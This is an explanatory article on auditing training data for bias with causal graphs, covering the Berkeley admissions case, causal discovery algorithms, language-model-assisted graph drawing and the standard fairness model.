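# Fairness auditing with causal graphs: finding and reducing bias in training data

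## What a causal graph adds to a fairness audit

A fairness audit examines whether a decision procedure disadvantages people because of a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex, religion or disability. The audit may cover the procedure itself or the data that will be used to build one. Most audits are statistical, meaning that the auditor compares outcomes or error rates between groups and reports the difference. In a causal audit, the auditor also investigates how that difference arose. The auditor draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and traces the routes by which the protected attribute could have affected the outcome.

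A machine-learning model trained on past decisions learns to reproduce their patterns, whatever caused them. Suppose a bank approved fewer loans for women than for men. Loan officers may have discriminated against women, or women may have applied more often for a type of loan that the bank rarely grants to anyone. The approval rates could be the same in both cases, but the bank would need to fix different things.

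### The parts of a causal graph

Take a supermarket chain that hires cashiers, and an auditor who wants to know why applicants of a minority religion get fewer of the jobs. The records contain each applicant's religion, home region, availability at weekends and previous experience, and whether the chain hired them. The auditor draws an arrow from one variable to another wherever the one directly influences the other:

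- religion → weekend availability → hired, because some applicants keep a day of rest and the shops need weekend staff
- religion → hired, in case managers favour their own
- home region → religion, and home region → hired, because people tend to grow up in the local religion and some regions have more vacancies
- experience → hired

No route along these arrows leads back to where it began, so the diagram is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG.

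Weekend availability is a *mediator* because religion influences hiring through it. Home region is a *confounder*, a common cause of religion and hiring. It would link the two even if no manager cared about religion and every applicant could work on Sundays. Hiring is a *collider* because several arrows meet there. Colliders cause problems when an auditor looks only at people who share one value of them, such as those who were hired. If religion and experience are unrelated among applicants, they will probably still be related among the cashiers on the payroll, because applicants who could not work weekends needed some other strength to be hired. An auditor with only payroll records would find that minority cashiers have more experience, and might wrongly conclude that minority applicants do too.

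A variable's role determines what happens when the auditor compares people who share the same value of it. Comparing applicants from the same region removes the confounder's contribution to the gap. Comparing applicants with the same availability removes the mediator's contribution, which is useful if the auditor wants to measure only the direct influence of religion but misleading if she wants to measure its total influence. Comparing people who share the same value of a collider creates a new association. The calculation is the same in each case, and the auditor can't tell from the numbers alone whether a column is a mediator or a collider.

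A graph shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. A *structural causal model* adds that detail. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) defines it by four components: the observed variables, background variables that represent everything unmeasured, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution for the background variables. In the supermarket, the equation for hiring would take religion, region, availability and experience as inputs, along with any unmeasured influences on the manager's decision.

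An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If the chain treated every applicant as available at weekends, a constant "yes" would replace the equation for availability, and the arrow from religion into it would disappear. Any remaining gap in hiring would come through another path. Selecting only the applicants who are available is different, because that group has its own mix of religions and regions.

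An experimenter can't change an applicant's race or religion, but can change what the employer sees. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) analyses an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés. Employers called back 157 of the 2,435 résumés with Black-sounding names (6.45%) and 235 of the 2,435 with white-sounding names (9.65%). Because the assignment was random, the difference of 3.2 percentage points is an effect of the name. As the textbook notes, critics can still object that the effect of perceived race may differ from the effect of actual race. An auditor who has only historical records can't run such an experiment, so she has to rely on assumptions about how the records arose, which she writes down in a causal graph.

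### Three statistical measures

Statistical audits mostly rely on three measures, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives their current definitions. Here, *A* is the protected attribute, *Y* is the true outcome (such as whether a borrower repays), and *Ŷ* is the model's prediction or decision.

*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1). The *gap* is the difference between the two rates. The same calculation works on raw data, with the recorded outcome in place of the prediction.

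*Equalized odds* allows overall approval rates to differ between groups, but requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and likewise among those who would default. *Calibration* requires that, among people who received the same prediction, the same share of each group repays.

The last two measures, equalized odds and calibration, conflict even though they sound similar. Imagine 100 older applicants, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 younger ones, of whom 20 would. A lender satisfies equalized odds by approving 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both age groups. It approves 50 older applicants, of whom 40 repay (80%), and 32 younger ones, of whom 16 repay (50%). Calibration fails because approved older applicants are more likely to repay than approved younger ones. Kleinberg and colleagues and, independently, Chouldechova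 proved that the conflict is general. As Ferrara explains, no predictor can satisfy both measures when the groups differ in their underlying rates, except in highly restrictive cases.

Equalized odds and calibration have another weakness when the data may be biased, because both compare predictions with the recorded outcome as if it were correct. If the record consists of past decisions by biased managers, a model that copied every decision would satisfy both measures perfectly. Demographic parity does not depend on the record being right, which is one reason causal audits of training data usually start from the demographic parity gap.

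According to Ferrara, auditors typically compute one such number and compare it with a fixed threshold. A common choice is the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Ferrara objects that a single number is unreliable for small groups and mixes unjustified bias with differences explained by legitimate, task-relevant features. More data would fix the unreliability, but it would not separate the bias from the legitimate differences, as admissions records from 1973 show.

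### The Berkeley admissions records

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications to its graduate programmes. It admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025). The women's rate was 9.6 points lower than the men's, or 78% of it, just under the four-fifths line. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell investigated whether the university was discriminating and found no significant difference between the sexes when they looked department by department.

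Much of the later literature quotes a gap of 14 points instead of 9.6. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a review of the limits of fairness requirements, makes clear that the larger figure comes from the six largest departments, which received 4,526 of the applications, a little over a third. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, print the figures below and remark that the bias looks worse in those departments than on the campus as a whole. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from their figures.

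| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Men's rate minus women's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.3% | +14.2 |

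Women did better than men in four of the six departments, and men led by only three or four points in the other two, so those leads could not produce the overall gap of 14 points. The gap arose because women mostly applied to departments that were harder to enter. Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants, and 51% of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. The other four departments admitted a much smaller share. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference vanishes or reverses once the data are divided into groups.

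Freedman and colleagues remove the influence of department choice by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women, so a 14-point gap in favour of men becomes a 4-point gap in favour of women. Nearly all of that 4-point gap comes from Department A, which had only 108 female applicants. The same calculation on the other five departments gives 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. The figures are better evidence that the departments did not favour men overall than that they favoured women.

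Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. Bhadane and colleagues point out that if one department favours men and another favours women, the average direct effect may be zero even though neither department is fair. This is a good reason to read the table row by row as well.

### Two explanations of one gap

A simplified model makes it possible to follow the arithmetic exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim reduce Berkeley to three variables: sex, department (arts and humanities, or sciences) and admission. Sex has an arrow to department and an arrow to admission, and department has an arrow to admission. Half the applicants are men. The equations contain three adjustable numbers:

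- *l* is the effect of sex on department choice. Half the women apply to the sciences, and a share 0.5 + *l* of the men.
- *b* is the effect of department on admission, the advantage of applying to the sciences.
- *a* is the direct effect of sex on admission, the advantage that a man has over a woman in the same department.

A woman who applies to the arts has a 10% chance of admission. The women's overall rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.5*b*. The men's is 0.1 + *a* + (0.5 + *l*) × *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

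gap = *a* + *l* × *b*

The term *a* corresponds to the direct path from sex to admission, and the product *l* × *b* to the indirect path through department. The product would be zero if men and women chose departments at the same rates, or if all departments were equally hard to enter, because an indirect effect requires both links.

If *a* = 0, *l* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, the arts admit 10% of their applicants and the sciences admit 80%, regardless of sex. Seventy per cent of the men and 50% of the women apply to the sciences, so the university admits 59% of the men and 45% of the women. The gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 points, and all of it comes from department choice.

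Plečko and Bareinboim then imagine a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs' experts propose a rival account. Men still favour the sciences (*l* = 0.2), but department makes no difference to admission (*b* = 0) and men have a direct advantage of *a* = 0.14. The gap is again 14 points, but this time all of it is direct discrimination. Setting *l* to zero instead of *b* would give the same result, because the product of *l* and *b* is zero either way. The rival account implies lower admission rates, 24% for men and 10% for women, but raising its starting rate from 10% to 45% gives 59% and 45%, the same as the first account. A court that knew only the two admission rates could not tell whether the admissions staff had favoured men, however many applications it counted.

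The two accounts have different consequences for anyone who trains a model on the records. Suppose the university deletes the column for sex and trains a model to predict admission from department alone. If department choice produced the gap, the model learns that the sciences admit 80% and the arts 10%, and its predictions for men and women still differ by 14 points. If direct discrimination produced the gap, the predictions differ by only about 0.6 points. This small difference remains because the sciences have more male applicants and so a slightly higher admission rate, which the model learns.

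Admission rates by department would show which of these two accounts is right. Under the discrimination account, men lead by 14 points within each department, and under the department account they do not lead at all. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), which proposes a framework for fairness audits in law, describes the comparison within departments as isolating the direct path. A statistical auditor could make the same comparison without drawing a graph, but she would have no reason to divide the applicants by department rather than by some other column. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that holding department constant in the Berkeley case is sensible only because we understand that department choice has a causal relationship with admission.

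Isolating the direct path does not settle whether the indirect path is acceptable. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* argues that the outcome can be judged unfair for that reason, even if every admissions committee was impartial.

### The assumptions in the missing arrows

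An arrow from sex to admission means only that sex may directly influence admission. The three-arrow graph is equally compatible with a model in which *a* = 0, one in which *a* = 0.14, and one in which sex matters only in the sciences. The auditor makes a stronger claim by leaving an arrow out. As Plečko and Bareinboim stress, this amounts to claiming that one variable certainly does not directly influence another.

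The supermarket graph has no arrow from religion to experience, which may be right. But if other employers have been turning minority applicants away for years, the graph needs that arrow, and experience becomes a second mediator through which past discrimination affects the new decision. An auditor who left the arrow out would treat experience as a neutral qualification and miss that part of the harm.

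Unrecorded common causes need the same care. Graphs usually show one as a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects, and leaving that arrow out is also an assumption. The usual Berkeley graph has no such arrow between department choice and admission, although the statistician William Kruskal objected early on that the two might share a hidden cause. *Fair Enough?* concludes that the causal structure has revealed the absence of direct discrimination, but this conclusion depends on assuming that there is no such hidden cause.

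Each arrow an auditor adds to be safe makes the graph compatible with more explanations of the same data, until she can no longer compute the quantity she wants. Researchers call a quantity *identifiable* if she can compute it from the observed data once she has assumed the graph. In causal auditing, she mostly has to assume enough to make the important quantities identifiable, and be able to defend each assumption to people who know how the decisions were made.

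### Origins and order of work

The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first diagrams of this kind in 1921. He and the social scientists who adopted them used simple linear equations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the diagrams into a general theory, set out in *Causality* (2000), and used the Berkeley admissions as an example of a direct effect. Researchers in algorithmic fairness adopted the approach around 2017. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair if it would stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. Zhang and colleagues (2017) and Nabi and Shpitser (2018) studied the effects of particular paths, so that an auditor could object to one path and accept another. A separate line of work, including that of Plečko and Bareinboim, tries to explain an observed gap by the mechanisms behind it.

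An audit that draws on this work roughly follows these steps, though the auditor may have to return to the first step if the last one gives a bad result.

1. Draw the graph, using the knowledge of people familiar with the decisions and, where it helps, algorithms that search the data for possible graphs.
2. Decide which of the paths from the protected attribute to the outcome are unfair. This is a moral and legal judgement, and no calculation can replace it.
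3. Examine how the records came to exist: who is missing from them, what they measure badly, and whether the recorded outcomes are themselves biased decisions.
4. Measure how much of the gap each path accounts for.
5. Test individual cases by asking what would have happened to the same person with a different protected attribute.
6. Repair the training data, so that the influence of the unfair paths no longer reaches the model.
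7. Alternatively, or in addition, train the model under constraints that block those paths.
8. Repeat the analysis with other plausible graphs, and with hidden common causes of various strengths, to see whether the verdict survives.

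## Drawing the graph from expert knowledge and from data

An auditor can draw a causal graph by hand with people who know the decisions well, run an algorithm that searches the data for graphs that fit, or ask a language model which variables usually influence which. Most audits need a mixture of these methods, because the data alone rarely settle the direction of every arrow and no expert knows every relationship. A simplified graph called the standard fairness model is enough for many audits and requires far fewer choices to draw.

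### Drawing the graph by hand

The auditor first lists the variables, starting with the columns of the data set and adding things that may have shaped the outcome but were not recorded. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) discusses Adult, a data set that researchers often use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Adult records education, occupation and working hours, but not inherited wealth or unequal access to schooling. A graph of the recorded columns alone would show education as a personal qualification and leave out whatever made it unequal. People affected by the decisions can help identify missing variables, since they may know of informal practices that no administrative record contains.

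Next she orders the variables by when the events they describe happened, even if they were recorded together. An application form may record schooling and weekend availability on the same day, although the schooling came years earlier. A later event can't influence an earlier one, so the order rules out one of the two possible directions of influence for each pair.

For each pair, she then asks whether she can rule out a direct influence of the earlier variable on the later one. An influence is direct if it doesn't pass through other variables on the list. If older applicants do better only because they have more experience, and experience is on the list, the graph needs age → experience → hired but no arrow from age to hired. When in doubt, she keeps the arrow, because leaving it out is a stronger claim than including it.

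The number of questions grows quickly, since ten variables make 45 pairs and thirteen make 78. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen variables from the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. A medical expert helped them connect 27 of the 78 pairs. Smoking raises blood pressure, for example, and diabetes damages the kidneys.

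Their graph has weaknesses common in hand-drawn graphs. It depends on one expert and the published literature, and the team drew it after the data existed. It also contains loops, which a DAG does not allow. For example, a failing heart and failing kidneys can each harm the other. Separate columns for kidney function at different times would remove such a loop, but this data set has only one measurement per patient.

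### Why several graphs fit the same data

*Causal discovery* algorithms look for patterns of dependence in the data and infer which graphs could have produced them. The most useful pattern is *conditional independence*, where two variables are related overall but unrelated among people who have the same value of a third.

Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply to the supermarket chain from the previous section, and 800 of the younger and 400 of the older applicants can work at weekends. The chain hires half of those who can and a tenth of those who can't, whatever their age. It therefore hires 420 younger applicants and 260 older ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. Among applicants with the same availability, there is no gap.

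If *A* is age, *B* is availability and *C* is hiring, the data show that *A* and *C* are related, but not once *B* is held fixed. Four graphs connect the three variables in a row:

| Graph | *A* and *C* overall | *A* and *C* among people with the same *B* | Effect of *A* on *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* → *B* → *C* | related | unrelated | all of the gap |
| *A* ← *B* → *C* | related | unrelated | none |
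| *A* ← *B* ← *C* | related | unrelated | none |
| *A* → *B* ← *C* | unrelated | related | none |

The data rule out the last graph, in which *B* is a collider, but fit the other three equally well. For example, a model in which availability determines age can reproduce every count exactly by using the observed proportions of young applicants, which are two thirds among the available and a quarter among the unavailable. Data on more applicants would not distinguish the three graphs, because they form an *equivalence class*, a set of graphs that imply the same independences.

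The graphs in this class have very different implications for a fairness audit. In the first graph, age causes the whole 16-point gap, while in the second, age has no effect on hiring and the gap is spurious.

We know from common sense that nothing in the table can cause a person's age, so the line between age and availability must point from age to availability. This also fixes the direction of the other line, which must point from availability to hiring because the opposite direction would make availability a collider, and the data have ruled that out.

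### How the algorithms search

One family of algorithms works by testing independences. The best-known member is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It proceeds as follows:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line that has no direction.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either overall or once some other variables are held fixed. Remember which variables those were.
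3. Look for variables *A* and *C* that have no line between them but are both connected to *B*. If *B* was not among the variables that made them independent, *B* must be a collider, so draw *A* → *B* ← *C*.
4. Direct any other line for which one direction would create a loop or a new collider.

Some lines usually stay undirected, and the result represents an equivalence class of graphs. For the supermarket data, it would be *A* – *B* – *C*, without arrowheads.

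PC relies on two assumptions that matter in an audit. The first is that the data include every common cause of any two variables. A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), drops this assumption but leaves more of the graph undetermined. The second assumption is *faithfulness*, which means that variables look independent only because of the structure of the graph, not because two influences happen to cancel out.

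Biases can cancel out, though. If a university favours women by 14 points in every department, but men gain 14 points by applying to easier departments, the overall admission rates are equal. PC would then remove the line between sex and admission at its first test and miss the discrimination. It would also wrongly classify department as a collider and draw an arrow from admission back to department choice.

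A second family of methods scores graphs, typically by how well they fit the data minus a penalty for complexity, and looks for the best one. These methods can't try every graph. With three variables, each of the three pairs can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or none, which makes 27 combinations, or 25 graphs after excluding the two that form loops. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 3,781,503 graphs for six variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that checked a million graphs a second would need about 132,000 years to check all the graphs for ten variables.

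Score-based algorithms therefore don't score every graph. *Concomitant DAG Learning* (2026) describes the usual alternative, a greedy search that starts from some graph and repeatedly moves to a better neighbour, meaning a graph that differs by one added, removed or reversed arrow. The search stops when no neighbour is better, so it may miss the best graph overall. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) moves between equivalence classes instead of single graphs, and under certain assumptions it finds the right class with enough data.

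Searching by class does not make the task much smaller. According to *Improved learning of Bayesian networks* (2013), a class contains fewer than 3.7 graphs on average for up to nine variables. Some classes are very large, however. If ten variables are all directly connected to each other, all 3,628,800 possible orderings fit the data equally well.

A third approach, LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model), can sometimes find the direction of a single arrow. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise that does not follow a bell curve. If *A* causes *B*, the part of *B* that *A* does not explain is independent of *A*, but the part of *A* that *B* does not explain is still related to *B*. The method works only as well as these assumptions hold, and yes-or-no columns such as "hired" do not fit them.

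On real data, the algorithms often disagree with experts and with one another. Nagesh and colleagues ran four of them on the heart-failure records and checked which of the expert's 27 connections each one found, ignoring direction. LiNGAM found ten, PC and FCI seven each, and GES six. They also drew between one and four connections that the expert had not. Some of the mismatch may come from the expert's mistakes, and 299 patients are too few to detect many real influences.

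The Adult dataset has far more records, but the algorithms' results still differ. Zanna and colleagues found that PC drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes, for example through marital status and working hours. GES also drew the direct arrow from sex to income, but it drew no route from race to income. The only route that FCI could fully direct ran from marital status to income. An auditor who used GES alone might report that race does not influence income, when she knows only that one algorithm found no such route among these columns. A later section covers how to measure this uncertainty.

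### Adding what the auditor already knows

Fairness audits have an advantage over most other uses of causal discovery because the auditor already knows which columns are protected attributes and which is the outcome. If nothing in the table can influence age, and the outcome comes after everything else, she can forbid all arrows into age and all arrows out of the outcome. With ten variables, this cuts the number of possible graphs from 4.2 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.0 × 10¹⁷, a fortieth as many. If there are three protected attributes, and nothing in the table influences them, including one another, about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ graphs remain. Knowing the complete time order would leave 3.5 × 10¹³, because each of the 45 pairs would have either an arrow from the earlier variable to the later one or no arrow.

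The remaining numbers are still huge, but forbidden arrows also help to determine the direction of others, as in the supermarket example. *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) uses this approach on a data set about school pupils. The researchers started with a partly directed graph from an algorithm, added that age influences which school a pupil attends and whether the pupil gets extra support, and ruled out any arrow into the protected attribute. They then used standard rules to direct more of the lines.

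Sometimes the auditor can leave the remaining lines undirected. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. Zuo, Wei and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that a partly directed graph can be enough to meet this requirement, provided that nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. The auditor can then tell which variables the attribute influences, and a model that uses only the others meets the requirement.

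In *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025) report that algorithms learn more accurate graphs when given this kind of knowledge. Their earlier workshop paper, *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (2024), tested the idea and gives detailed figures. They sorted the variables into three tiers: protected attributes, which no other variable may influence; ordinary predictors; and the outcome, which may not influence any other variable. They took eight graphs with 5 to 37 variables whose arrows they knew, generated data from each, and had three algorithms reconstruct the graph with and without the tiers. They repeated this 30 times for each of three sample sizes.

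The table shows their results as a percentage of the number of arrows in the true graph. Hill-climbing is a simple greedy search that starts with no arrows.

| Algorithm | Correct arrows, without tiers | Correct arrows, with tiers | Wrong arrows, without tiers | Wrong arrows, with tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill-climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

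Hill-climbing gave the best results with the tiers, which halved its share of wrong arrows. LiNGAM improved by more percentage points but still drew many wrong arrows. PC improved least because the researchers could apply the tiers only at the end, to lines it had left undirected. More data did not make up for leaving out the tiers. The average share of wrong arrows without tiers was 54% with 500 records and 59% with 10,000, compared with 33% and 41% with tiers.

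Part of this improvement is automatic, because an algorithm can't draw a wrong arrow that the tiers forbid. The gain in correct arrows is better evidence that the knowledge also helped with the rest of the graph. But the knowledge was always right in these tests, because the researchers chose only variables with no causes in the true graph as protected attributes.

The rule that no arrows may point into the protected attribute may be wrong in a real audit. In the supermarket example, home region influenced religion. An auditor who forbade all arrows into religion would push the algorithm towards drawing an arrow from religion to region instead. Region would then become a mediator in the graph, and she would count a spurious part of the gap as an effect of religion. The rule is safe for age, but for religion, disability or marital status she needs to check it against the columns she has.

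### Four kinds of structure

Cohausz and colleagues also wanted to know whether the learned graphs were good enough to support conclusions about fairness. They sort protected attributes into four classes, according to how each is connected to the outcome:

- **Problematic:** the attribute influences the outcome directly, through a mediator or both, and the effects point the same way. Ethnicity may lower a pupil's grade because a teacher discriminates. Whether the influence is actually unfair remains a human judgement.
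- **Unproblematic:** nothing connects the attribute to the outcome. Sex influences height, but neither has anything to do with passing a course.
- **Blocked:** the attribute does not influence the outcome, but it does influence something that is correlated with the outcome.
- **Opposing effects:** the attribute appears to influence the outcome directly and through a mediator, in opposite directions.

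The blocked class is easy to mishandle. In an example from Cohausz and colleagues, motivation determines how well students do in two courses, and the professor of the first course discriminates against one sex. If he takes ten points off every woman's mark, a woman with 60 points has done as well as a man with 70. The second course is fair, and a model that predicts its results from sex and the first mark can correct for the lost points. If a well-meaning analyst deletes the sex column, the model treats the woman's 60 like a man's 60 and predicts too low a result for her. The analyst should therefore keep both columns or delete both.

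If nobody has recorded motivation, women appear to lose points in the first course and to have an unexplained advantage in the second. That advantage only corrects for the earlier discrimination, but an auditor who took the graph literally would conclude that the second professor favours women.

With the tiers, hill-climbing correctly classified more than 75% of the problematic attributes and about 67% of the blocked ones, but only about 35% of those with opposing effects. The tiers improved the arrows more than the classification. The algorithms often put attributes with opposing effects in the problematic class, which at least draws attention to them. An auditor who finds an attribute in that class should therefore ask whether an unrecorded variable such as motivation could explain the pattern.

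### Asking a language model

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what influences education, jobs and income, so it can use column names to suggest arrows between columns. The simplest method is to ask the model about each pair of columns in turn. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, tried to improve on this by combining the model's answers with statistics from the data.

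Their method first queries the model to find which variables have no causes among the others, and works outwards from those. It then gives every remaining pair a priority score based on how strongly the two variables are related in the data, the model's confidence in its answer, and how often the method has already queried the pair. It queries the highest-scoring pair and adds the arrow if the answer is yes and no loop results. It stops when it reaches a limit on the number of queries or when no pair scores highly enough.

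To test it on data with known causes, they built an artificial version of Adult with 15 variables and 28 arrows. The graph has direct arrows from sex and race to income, and 25 indirect routes from sex, race and age. They then made the task harder by adding random errors, changing 5% of the entries in categorical columns, and letting a hidden "privilege" variable influence education, capital gains and working hours. The results are averages over four such data sets.

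| Method | Arrows drawn | Share of drawn arrows that were correct | Share of the 28 true arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | 46% |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 33% | 81% |
| Language model, working outwards only | 64 | 33% | 75% |
| GES | 44 | 37% | 58% |
| PC | 33 | 35% | 42% |

The new method drew few arrows, and most of them were right. It was the only method that found the direct arrows from sex and race to income without adding a false one from age. Both simpler language-model methods added the false arrow, and neither GES nor PC found either of the true ones. But the new method missed more than half of the true arrows overall, so it could understate the indirect influence of sex and race.

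An auditor should expect worse results than these, because Zanna and Sano tried 200 combinations of settings on each data set and chose the ones whose graphs came closest to the true graph, which an auditor does not have. They also based the true graph on the fairness literature. A language model that has read the same literature may agree with the graph because it shares the assumptions behind it, and the test can't show whether those assumptions hold in a particular company. Zanna and Sano warn that a model's answers may reflect social stereotypes.

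A graph can also be accurate overall but useless for an audit. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for three complete graphs, then had it merge the best two and correct the result. One test used a published graph about Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex influences the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. Over five runs, the method's graphs were more accurate on average than those from two simpler ways of questioning the same model.

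Yet it missed the influence of sex in all five runs. In four of them, its final graph had no arrows out of sex, so the calculated effect was exactly zero and the test would have looked fair. Across all three methods, the conclusion about sex was wrong in 12 of 15 runs. The correction step caused much of the problem. The researchers had told the model to delete weakly justified arrows, and in three runs it deleted every remaining arrow out of sex. One missing arrow out of 19 hardly changes the accuracy score, but here it removed the entire effect.

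The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a July 2024 model that is much weaker than current ones, so the error rate may be lower today. In any case, Nagesh and colleagues suggest a remedy that is easy to apply, which is to keep every arrow that starts at the protected attribute unless the model gives a reason to delete it. The auditor can then check those reasons with someone who knows the field.

### The standard fairness model

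Many of the arrows that are hardest to establish make no difference to the main results of an audit. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore propose a template, the *standard fairness model*, in which the auditor only has to sort the variables into four groups:

- the protected attribute, *X*
- confounders, *Z*, which the attribute does not influence
- mediators, *W*, which it may influence
- the outcome, *Y*

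The attribute and the confounders may each influence the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators may influence the outcome. A double-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders allows for unrecorded common causes. The graph does not specify the arrows between variables in the same group.

Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of COMPAS, software that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. It labels non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. The graph has seven variables, so drawing it in full means considering 21 pairs. In the template, race is the attribute and the prediction is the outcome, which leaves only five variables to sort. Age and sex are confounders, while juvenile offences, earlier adult offences and the seriousness of the charge are mediators. The template doesn't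 require anyone to decide whether a juvenile record influences the seriousness of a later charge.

They prove that this loses nothing for a large class of measures. If two full graphs sort the variables into the same four groups, they give the same direct, indirect and spurious effects for the whole population, for one group of people, such as non-white defendants, and for people who share the same confounders, such as men aged 25. This is because the calculations treat the mediators as a block. They use how often each combination of juvenile record, adult record and charge occurs, and how often the software labels people with that combination as high-risk, but not the order in which the three influenced one another.

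The template still makes strong assumptions. The variables have to be sorted correctly, and some are hard to place. Plečko and Bareinboim mention zip code as a typical confounder, but if landlords turn people away because of their race, then race influences where they live and zip code is a mediator. The part of the gap that runs through zip code is then an effect of race rather than a spurious association.

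Letting an algorithm sort variables into confounders and mediators can lead to serious errors. When Nagesh and colleagues sorted the heart-failure variables according to the graph from FCI, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat was the only one of the expert's mediators that remained a mediator. The others became confounders. The estimated indirect effect of sex on death changed from −4.5% with the expert's graph to +5.0% with FCI's, although the first estimate was too imprecise to be reliable.

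The template also assumes that no hidden common causes link the groups of variables, except those linking the attribute and the confounders. The Berkeley model from the previous section shows how much this assumption matters. In that model, 70% of the men and 50% of the women applied to the sciences, which admitted 80% of their applicants, while the arts admitted 10%. Department choice explained the whole 14-point gap in admission rates.

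Suppose that applicants differ in mathematical preparation, which nobody recorded, and that preparation has the same distribution among men and women. The best-prepared 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences. The admissions staff ignore the department and judge applicants by their preparation, but they set a lower bar for men. They admit 80% of the best-prepared 70% of men, 80% of the best-prepared 50% of women, and 10% of everyone else. Each department's records are the same as before, but now the whole gap is due to direct discrimination. An auditor who used the template would attribute all of it to department choice.

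A full graph that left out that hidden cause would mislead the auditor in the same way, so the risk of missing it is no reason to prefer a full graph. She does need a full graph, or at least the arrows among the mediators, if she wants to accept one mediator and object to another. In the COMPAS example, a court might accept the influence of adult offences but not that of juvenile ones, and it would then matter whether the juvenile record influenced the adult one. Some methods repair data by editing the graph and generating new records from it, and these also need every arrow. Measures for individual people require further assumptions even with the full graph. The four groups are enough for a first estimate of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and the auditor can spend the time she saves on checking that she sorted the variables correctly and looking for hidden causes.

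## Deciding which influences of race or sex are unfair

A causal graph shows the paths by which race or sex may influence a decision, but not which of them are unfair. Some applicants to the supermarket chain from the earlier sections keep a day of rest and so can't work at weekends. Two auditors could agree on every arrow and number in the graph and still disagree about whether the chain may turn those applicants away. One might think it may because shops need weekend staff, while the other thinks the chain should rearrange its shifts.

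An auditor therefore has to decide which paths from race, sex or religion to the outcome are acceptable. She first has to decide what the attribute's column in the data represents, because the arrows around it depend on that. She should write down both decisions before calculating anything, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

### What the variable stands for

A column labelled "race" may stand for a *perceived category*, the group a decision-maker thinks a person belongs to. For example, a manager reading an application may form this impression from the applicant's name, school and address. The arrows in the causal graph then run from those features to perceived race.

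It may also stand for a *recorded category*, the entry on a form, which may match neither how others see the person nor how she sees herself. Only this version of race can directly influence a model that receives the recorded category as an input. The entry can't influence a manager who never sees the form, so in an audit of his decisions it is only an imperfect measurement of what he perceived.

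The race variable may instead stand for a *social position*, meaning membership of a group from birth and everything that has followed from it, such as where the family could live and which schools the children attended. The arrows then run from race to those features.

| What "race" stands for | Link with schooling | What the auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived category | schooling → race | unequal treatment at the moment of decision |
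| Recorded category | usually no direct arrow, because both reflect the person's background | a model's use of the column |
| Social position | race → schooling | unequal treatment, and earlier disadvantages that affect the decision through schooling |

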